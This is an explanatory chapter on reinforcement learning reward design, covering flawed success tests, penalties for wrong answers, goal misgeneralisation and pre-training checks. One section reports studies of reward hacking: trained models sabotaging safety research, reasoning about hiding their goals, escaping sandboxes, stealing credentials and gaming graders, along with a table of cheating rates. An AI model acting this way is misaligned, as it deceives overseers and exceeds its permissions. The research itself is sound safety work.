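### Final states that need no work

When an agent operates a computer, the success test is often a script that inspects files or databases after the agent finishes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, passing the test did not reliably mean the agent had done the task, and some errors overstated or understated performance by up to 100 per cent in relative terms.

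Their best-known example is τ-bench, where an agent answers simulated customers under a company's rules. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. In many of these, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct final database is then the same as the original, so the test can't distinguish an agent that explained the rule from one that never replied.

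Using such a test as a reward would be worse than using it as a benchmark, because a policy that started with a 20 per cent success rate could nearly double that rate by learning to do nothing.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built a large collection of computer tasks for reinforcement learning with this kind of error in mind. AI agents write both the tasks and the tests:

1. One agent, the Generator, writes a script that sets up the starting state and another that produces a correctly finished state.
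2. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the success test from the task description. It can inspect the two states but can't read the Generator's scripts. Otherwise, it might check that the agent had followed the Generator's procedure instead of checking the result.
3. A controlling agent runs the test, which must give exactly 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one. It must also avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points because a file exists without looking at its contents.
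4. If the test fails any condition, the two agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.
5. Several language models vote on whether the task is clear, feasible and hard to game. A strong model then attempts it, and a vision-language model judges the result from the final screenshot. If this judge and the test keep disagreeing, the test goes back for revision.

The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts another 1,278, which left 32,112 tasks in 110 software environments.

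If the starting state must score 0, an agent can't earn a reward for doing nothing. This requirement also excludes every task in which the agent should leave the computer alone, like the forbidden ticket change. A model trained only on the remaining tasks would never earn a reward for declining to act, so a designer who wants that behaviour has to test for it another way, such as by also checking the agent's reply.

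A test can also score the starting and finished states correctly but misjudge many states between them. One of Wang and colleagues' sample tasks is to highlight the cells in a revenue column that fall below the column's average. A test that looked for any highlighted cell would give 0 at the start and 1 at the end, but it would also accept a column in which every cell was highlighted. The vote and the trial attempts are meant to catch such errors, but they can catch only those that a voter thinks of or that the trial model happens to expose.

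Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks to train two models. On OSWorld-Verified, a separate benchmark of desktop tasks, success rose from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent for the smaller model and from 62.2 to 72.6 per cent for the larger one. Both models first learned to imitate another model's successful attempts. This left the smaller one at about 53 per cent, so its improvement came from reinforcement learning. On WebArena, a benchmark of websites, the gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points. The researchers did each of the largest training runs only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

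The models also learned to send several commands at once, which shortened attempts by 33 to 45 per cent without reducing success. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on steps, because attempts that ran out of steps earned less. As with the can, a limit on steps can favour speed even when the reward contains no term for speed.

All the tests still check only final states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends with the same files.

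### When guessing pays

A test that checks responses against stored answers needs a rule for scoring "I don't know". Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model believes its best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of p and admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score even when the guess is unlikely to be right. In group-based training, an honest "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer and less than any lucky guess in its group.

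Suppose a wrong answer costs k points instead. Answering is then worth

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident. The table gives the expected score for answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
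|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which sets how sure a model should be before answering. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. One answered nearly everything, with 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The other declined 52 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. If a right answer earns one point, the first model scores higher without a penalty, but the second scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

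A penalty for wrong answers in training can lead a model to decline too often, much as a penalty for damage can teach a robot to stay still. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and declining scores 0, a model that gets 30 per cent of questions right averages −1.8 by answering them all and 0 by declining them all. It would score higher by learning which questions it can answer, but always declining is easier to learn.

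*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it reduced false answers by 28.9 per cent across four sets of factual questions.

Another method asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

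where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model should state the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer with a confidence of 0, even though that confidence would be accurate.

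Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Ordinary training left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy hardly changed. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar kinds of question, where confidence was more accurate than after ordinary training but the errors often remained large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

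### What else a model learns from gaming its tasks

The reweighting rule explains why a rewarded form of cheating becomes more common on the training tasks, but not what the model will do on other tasks. A robot that learns to push cans has probably learned only about moving objects, but a language model uses the same network for every task, so learning to cheat on one task could change its behavior on others.

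*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study by Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat, from flattering the user to progressively more serious cheating. The experimenters then gave the model access to the code for its own reward, which it had never seen in training. It changed that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The effect was rare, and the tasks were artificial.

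Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), used programming tasks from the company's actual training. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to pass tests without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to those methods, and tested it in unrelated situations throughout training.

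The model learned to cheat, and its harmful behaviour in the other tests rose at about the same time, although training had not rewarded that behaviour. When the researchers asked the finished model to work on code for a safety research project that aimed to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear harmless while hiding other aims. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

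MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training instructions that allowed the model to game the tests, which is called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misbehaviour in other situations fell by 75 to 90 per cent. What counted as success and the reward for it were the same with and without the line, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. Their explanation is that imitating human text has already linked cheating with other bad behaviour, and permission weakens the link because the model is no longer breaking a rule. Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so a designer still has to repair the tests.

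One objection is that the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable tasks. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training scenarios in which models learned to exploit the flaw without being told to cheat. This is evidence that faulty tests can lead to cheating, but not that the cheating spreads to other behaviour.

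In a larger experiment in August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew could be gamed. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

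The model's misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 study. It appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when it had nothing to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. Its written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy the grader. Researchers at OpenAI use the term *reward-seeking* for this pattern, in which a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it. They report that, during training, several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

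This pattern makes the problem hard to find, because a standard test of good behaviour may contain nothing that such a model would cheat for. After investigating security incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating could plausibly have contributed to recent incidents of this kind, though their experiment shows only that it can produce such behaviour.

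### How often current models cheat

Measuring cheating requires its own test, which can also be wrong. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and language models are both unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants a known loophole in each task, so that a program can detect whether the agent used it. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but omits any others the agent finds.

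The security company Gray Swan launched the broadest current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds details of the method and some of the rates below.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
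|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which would count as a side effect if a robot did it.

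The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). According to CyberScoop, a security news site, how often a model cheated was unrelated to how capable it was, and the researchers suspect that it depends on training and alignment methods instead. When users challenged the models about breaking a rule, the models said that doing so was wrong less than half the time.

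Gray Swan's figures fit that suspicion, since the rates for two Google models are as far apart as 8.0 and 62.8 per cent. But the tracker measures behaviour in finished models and can't show which training criterion caused it. The models differ in their training tasks, graders, safety training and size, and a low rate could come from better tests, penalties for cheating or later training that suppressed it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model several times and change only the success criterion, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawer.

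## Goals that training episodes cannot tell apart

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if every training episode gets the right score. Suppose the task is to put a can beside a pot, and the pot stands in the same place in every training scene. One policy puts the can beside the pot. Another puts it 30 centimetres from the left edge of the table, which is also beside the pot. The two policies behave differently only if the pot is moved, so both earn 1 in every training episode, and no success test, however accurate, can score one above the other.

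If the policy then carries the can skilfully to the old place, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*. "Goal" here can mean the *success metric*, which is the measure that scores a policy, such as the reward, or the policy's *target states*, which are the states it steers towards. Training uses the success metric to shape the target states, but in any situation that training left out, they can differ from the target set that the criterion accepts.

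A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its score is one of its inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner bot often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than a random policy, although its observations included the penalties it was collecting.

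### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer, and randomizing it in more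 levels reduced the failure further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

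### Which goal is easier to learn

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour whichever goal relies on simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. For example, running right is useful throughout a CoinRun level, while recognising the coin would matter only near the end.

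An early lead can also grow, even though the reward doesn't favour either goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a policy that follows one of several fixed behaviours in each attempt. If behaviours 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r\*, have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the average reward is J, then under idealized training

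$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1-p_2)(r^*-J)$$

The ratio of the more common behaviour to the other therefore grows as long as some attempts still earn less than r\*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early policy runs to the end in 20 per cent of attempts, heads for the coin in 10 per cent and fails in the rest. By the time 99 per cent of attempts succeed, it runs to the end in about 92 per cent and heads for the coin in about 7 per cent, so the ratio has grown from two to one to about fourteen to one.

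Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model whose accuracy on one set of questions collapsed when it was rewarded for correct answers to another. They first trained the model to imitate two characters: "Alice", who answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob", who did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A, and accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. A character who answered under both labels would have earned just as much reward, but the model had not learned to imitate one. The researchers designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

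Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what agents learn without such preparation. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. In tests, they placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had not constrained most of these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted its preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally affected the choices more than colour did.

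A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Let an agent's attraction to an object be

$$V = s_{\text{shape}}\,w_{\text{shape}} + s_{\text{colour}}\,w_{\text{colour}}$$

where each s measures how strongly the network responds to a feature and each w is a weight that starts at zero. Training raises each weight in proportion to its s, so a feature's contribution to V grows in proportion to s². If shape is twice as salient as colour, it provides four fifths of the attraction. Suppose training on a red cross stops when V reaches 5. A blue cross then has an attraction of 4 and a red ring has 1. The model gives the agent a 95 per cent chance of preferring the cross, although shape and colour predicted the reward equally well.

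Earlier training also affects later learning. If the same agent now trains on a black cross, V starts at 4 and has to rise by only 1, of which black contributes 0.2. Without the first stage, black would have contributed 1. Brown and Young saw this in their agents, where a feature that both goals shared became stronger and held back learning about the new feature. But a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the variation. They used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

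In an earlier study, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggested that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

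Their agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it using either. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. This is probably because agents relying on the green channel could detect the line, while those relying on the red channel could detect only the gem. The apparent preference for shape or colour therefore came largely from which channel each agent had arbitrarily learned to use.

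### Would the bad episode have passed?

A designer can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a faulty criterion by applying the training criterion to an episode in which the policy misbehaved. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level earns no reward, so the criterion is sound and the fault lies in the training levels. A policy that shoves the pot towards the can passes its test, and a visual judge can give a high score for opening the wrong drawer, so in those cases the fault lies in the test or the judge.

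The two problems need different fixes. Rewriting the CoinRun reward wouldn't help while the coin stays at the end of every level, and more varied scenes wouldn't stop the robot from shoving the pot if the test still counted that as success.

Sometimes nobody knows how the criterion would have scored the episode. Shah and colleagues leave open whether one such case is goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If training included few such questions and the raters would have marked this answer down, the case is goal misgeneralisation. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the answer.

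### Robots that reach for the old place

Recent robot policies make a similar mistake. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

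These policies learned the tasks by imitating demonstrations, so their mistakes are not evidence about reinforcement learning or success criteria. The comparison is still useful because the demonstrations were ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels. Each object was always in nearly the same place, so reaching for the object looked the same as reaching for the place.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three models followed the scene and still went to the place for its original task. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, followed the instruction and went to where the newly named object had been in training. The first test had hidden this difference because both groups went to the same wrong place when the researchers moved the object.

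*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) also separated objects from places. A model called SmolVLA learned to imitate demonstrations by reinforcement learning agents that had access to exact object positions. Each of five objects appeared in three of five regions during training. SmolVLA grasped the requested object in 44 per cent of episodes with familiar combinations of object and region, and in none with new combinations. It still grasped some object in 31 per cent of episodes with new combinations, so it had kept some of its grasping skill.

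### What behaviour can establish

"Run to the end" is an observer's description of what a CoinRun agent does. Nobody has found that goal inside the agent, and other descriptions may fit just as well. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall that the coin had always stood beside, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to that estimate. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards therefore fitted different descriptions.

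Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it accomplishes the corresponding task well, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have desires or an inner representation of the goal. It does require that the agent could do the intended task with a little further training, since otherwise the failure may be a lack of ability. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether the behaviour looks more like that of a goal-seeking policy than that of an unoptimized one, and whether it earns a low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

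More observation of the same kind doesn't necessarily make an agent's choices in new conditions predictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical system has learned exactly how well two treatments work in its training population, where 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. A new drug then gives everyone that blood pressure. There are no data on how the treatments would work at that blood pressure in the other 60 per cent, so two internal models can fit every observation and still lead the system to recommend opposite treatments. In other cases, past behaviour is enough to rule out some of the agent's future choices.

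Behaviour can therefore rule out some descriptions of an agent's goal and support predictions about similar situations. An agent that repeatedly passes a visible coin is not seeking coins. To learn more, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as Zhang and colleagues did with π0.5. By a stricter count, the model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the instruction's influence on image processing reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it to 64. The network could already use the image to find the moved object, but a competing influence usually moved the arm towards the old place.

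### Varying what should not matter

Training episodes should therefore vary in features that are not meant to affect success. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few varied episodes may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour in only a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, it can end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

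In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned to seek the cheese reliably only when about 10 per cent of levels placed it elsewhere. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share, while one in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

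The range of variation also matters. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner. Agents trained with larger regions generalised better, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

A designer can also concentrate training on levels where the policy has the most *regret*, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on those levels more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested worked when only 1 per cent of levels separated the goals. But the best possible return is usually unknown, and poor estimates of it made one of these methods do worse than random sampling in the task with keys and chests. The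 approach also needs a way to generate levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

Episode length may need to vary too. In a grid game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for apples and could collect shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes with the same reward fixed this.

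Variation removes a shortcut but does not guarantee that the policy learns the intended task. When Emukpere and colleagues placed objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in about 2 per cent of episodes, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations. It rarely grasped anything, so it failed mostly because it lacked the ability.

For the can, the designer should move the pot and vary the can's colour, the lighting and the other objects on the table. These features should vary independently, because if a red can always comes with a pot on the left, the policy can use colour to infer the pot's position. Shah and colleagues warn that anticipating every relevant variation is difficult, since many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. For instance, if the table is always the same height, a policy that lowers the can to the table will earn the same reward as one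 that lowers it to a fixed height.

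## How designers choose and check a criterion

Most designers choose a reward by trying one, watching what the agent learns and then adjusting the reward. In a survey reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward this way. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and only two had used it to score example episodes, which requires no training.

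### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning on each step. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. In a one-hour session, participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

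A reward of 1 for every step without hunger describes this task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the experts added rewards meant to guide the agent. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did the task as well as the best policy for the exact reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent still passed with them in opposite corners. The other 53 per cent of the experts had therefore submitted a reward that didn't describe the task.

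One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This ranks the four situations sensibly, but it is a poor reward because an agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going to eat. Drinking there earns up to 0.3 per step, or about 0.17 if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent doesn't get thirsty until it arrives. A round trip earns 0.3 on each step there, 1 for each of about ten meals, and −1 on each step back, which averages only 0.13 per step. If the food were three steps away, the trip would average about 0.5, so a designer who tested only that layout would miss the problem.

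Most participants (83 per cent) ranked situations in this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over an episode.

Many participants also *overfitted* their rewards by tuning them to one algorithm or group of settings. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, their ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining one reward to state the task and another that the designer can tune to help the agent learn.

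### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards have faults similar to those in the grid exercise. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, often by writing to their authors. They propose eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

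| What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly rewarded a way of driving, and none of the eight studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| A ranking of episodes that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
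| Loopholes in learned behaviour | No catastrophic cases, but one car kept to the middle of the track when another path was better |
| Missing outcomes | For example, passenger comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | For example, repair costs that are also part of a collision penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

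The risk check compares a certain outcome with a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −10. If the car arrives with probability p, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-10) = 0$$

which gives p = 10/11. The reward therefore favours driving until more than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometres per crash. Even the strictest reward accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

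A realistic crash penalty could teach a policy early in training never to move, just as a damage penalty could with a robot arm. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary training aid, so the stated task stays the same.

### What a designer can afford to test

Designers can rarely test for exactly what they want. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends listing the objectives, finding measurable outcomes that capture them, and then choosing a subset that takes few resources to measure. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly advises starting from whatever the designer can verify most reliably with an acceptable use of resources. If the only available measure is a proxy, the designer should check directly that it tracks real success.

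For the can, a simulator provides exact positions and forces directly. On a real table, a camera can show whether the can is upright but not how hard the gripper squeezed it. A person could label the episodes instead, but labeling a training run of 5,000 episodes would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. It is therefore more practical to have people check an automated test than to have them replace it.

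The choice of criterion is also limited by how often the policy succeeds early in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a loose test accepts every real success and 5 per cent of failures, while a strict test accepts 70 per cent of real successes and 1 per cent of failures.

| Real success rate | Test | Attempts rewarded (%) | False successes among them (%) | Groups of eight with at least one reward (%) |
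|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loose | 9.8 | 49 | 56 |
| 5% | Strict | 4.5 | 21 | 31 |
| 50% | Loose | 52.5 | 5 | over 99 |
| 50% | Strict | 35.5 | 1 | 97 |

The same loose test is much worse for a weak starting policy, because nearly half of what it rewards is wrong. The strict test more than halves that share but leaves most groups without any reward. A designer can often avoid this tradeoff by first improving the policy with demonstrations, then using the strict test.

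These percentages are calculated as if errors were random. If the loose test always accepts one particular kind of failure, the error rate can grow during training. People usually notice an overly strict test because they investigate the low success rate it produces. They have less reason to investigate the high success rate from a loose test.

### Checks before training

The easiest check is to run a policy that does nothing. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (Kshirsagar and Rypkema, 2026) evaluates policies on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a box inside a circle. In 5 of 200 scenarios, the test passed after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, because the box started directly above the goal. The same five scenarios passed in every evaluation, so a policy that did nothing would score 2.5 per cent. Kshirsagar and Rypkema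 excluded successes in under a second, which cut one policy's success rate from 5 to 2.6 per cent and reduced the score to zero in six other evaluations.

Those policies learned by imitation, so the error affected only their scores. In reinforcement learning, the five scenarios would also have rewarded whatever the arm did in the first 0.3 seconds. Li and colleagues' algorithm would discard those scenarios.

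Next, the designer can try a policy that acts at random. If it passes, the designer should watch how it did so. Sometimes the policy has actually completed the task by accident, and Vasan and colleagues used the frequency of such successes to predict whether a robot would learn. Other times, the test has accepted behavior it shouldn't.

The designer can then score episodes whose quality is already known. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a number. An expert ranks some episodes, and the reward ranks the same episodes by their returns. If the two rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, with no ties, the score is

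$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Four episodes make six pairs, so one disagreement gives a score of 4/6, or 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

The researchers tested the agreement score with 11 practitioners, using the same food-and-water task as Booth and colleagues. When participants saw two candidate rewards without the score, they picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent with the score, and to 95 per cent with both the score and a chart of the rankings. Scores based on 12 episodes correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. The researchers didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the episodes.

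A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the agreement score, and 20 per cent otherwise. Both groups could see the return for every example episode, so they differed only in whether they saw the agreement score. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious with the score, taking 44 weight adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it.

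The bad examples have to be hard to tell from successes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write rewards, describes a check that each reward scores an expert above a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Near misses, such as a can that is in the right place but still in the gripper, are more informative, and Song and colleagues found errors in robot benchmarks in such cases. If the criterion is a learned model, the designer should also compare its scores for failures and successes, as Luo and colleagues did for the two drawers.

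Finally, the designer can build a model of the task small enough to solve exactly, and compute the best policy for the reward. Booth and colleagues found the invalid rewards this way. If the best policy in the small model is wrong, better training won't fix the problem. A correct policy is weaker evidence about the reward, because the model contains only the shortcuts that the designer put in.

### Checks on a trained policy

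Once a policy has trained, somebody should watch its successes as well as its failures. If a share s of the successes are false, the chance of seeing at least one among n randomly chosen successes is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If s is 5 per cent, watching 60 episodes gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The designer should repeat the check as training changes the policy.

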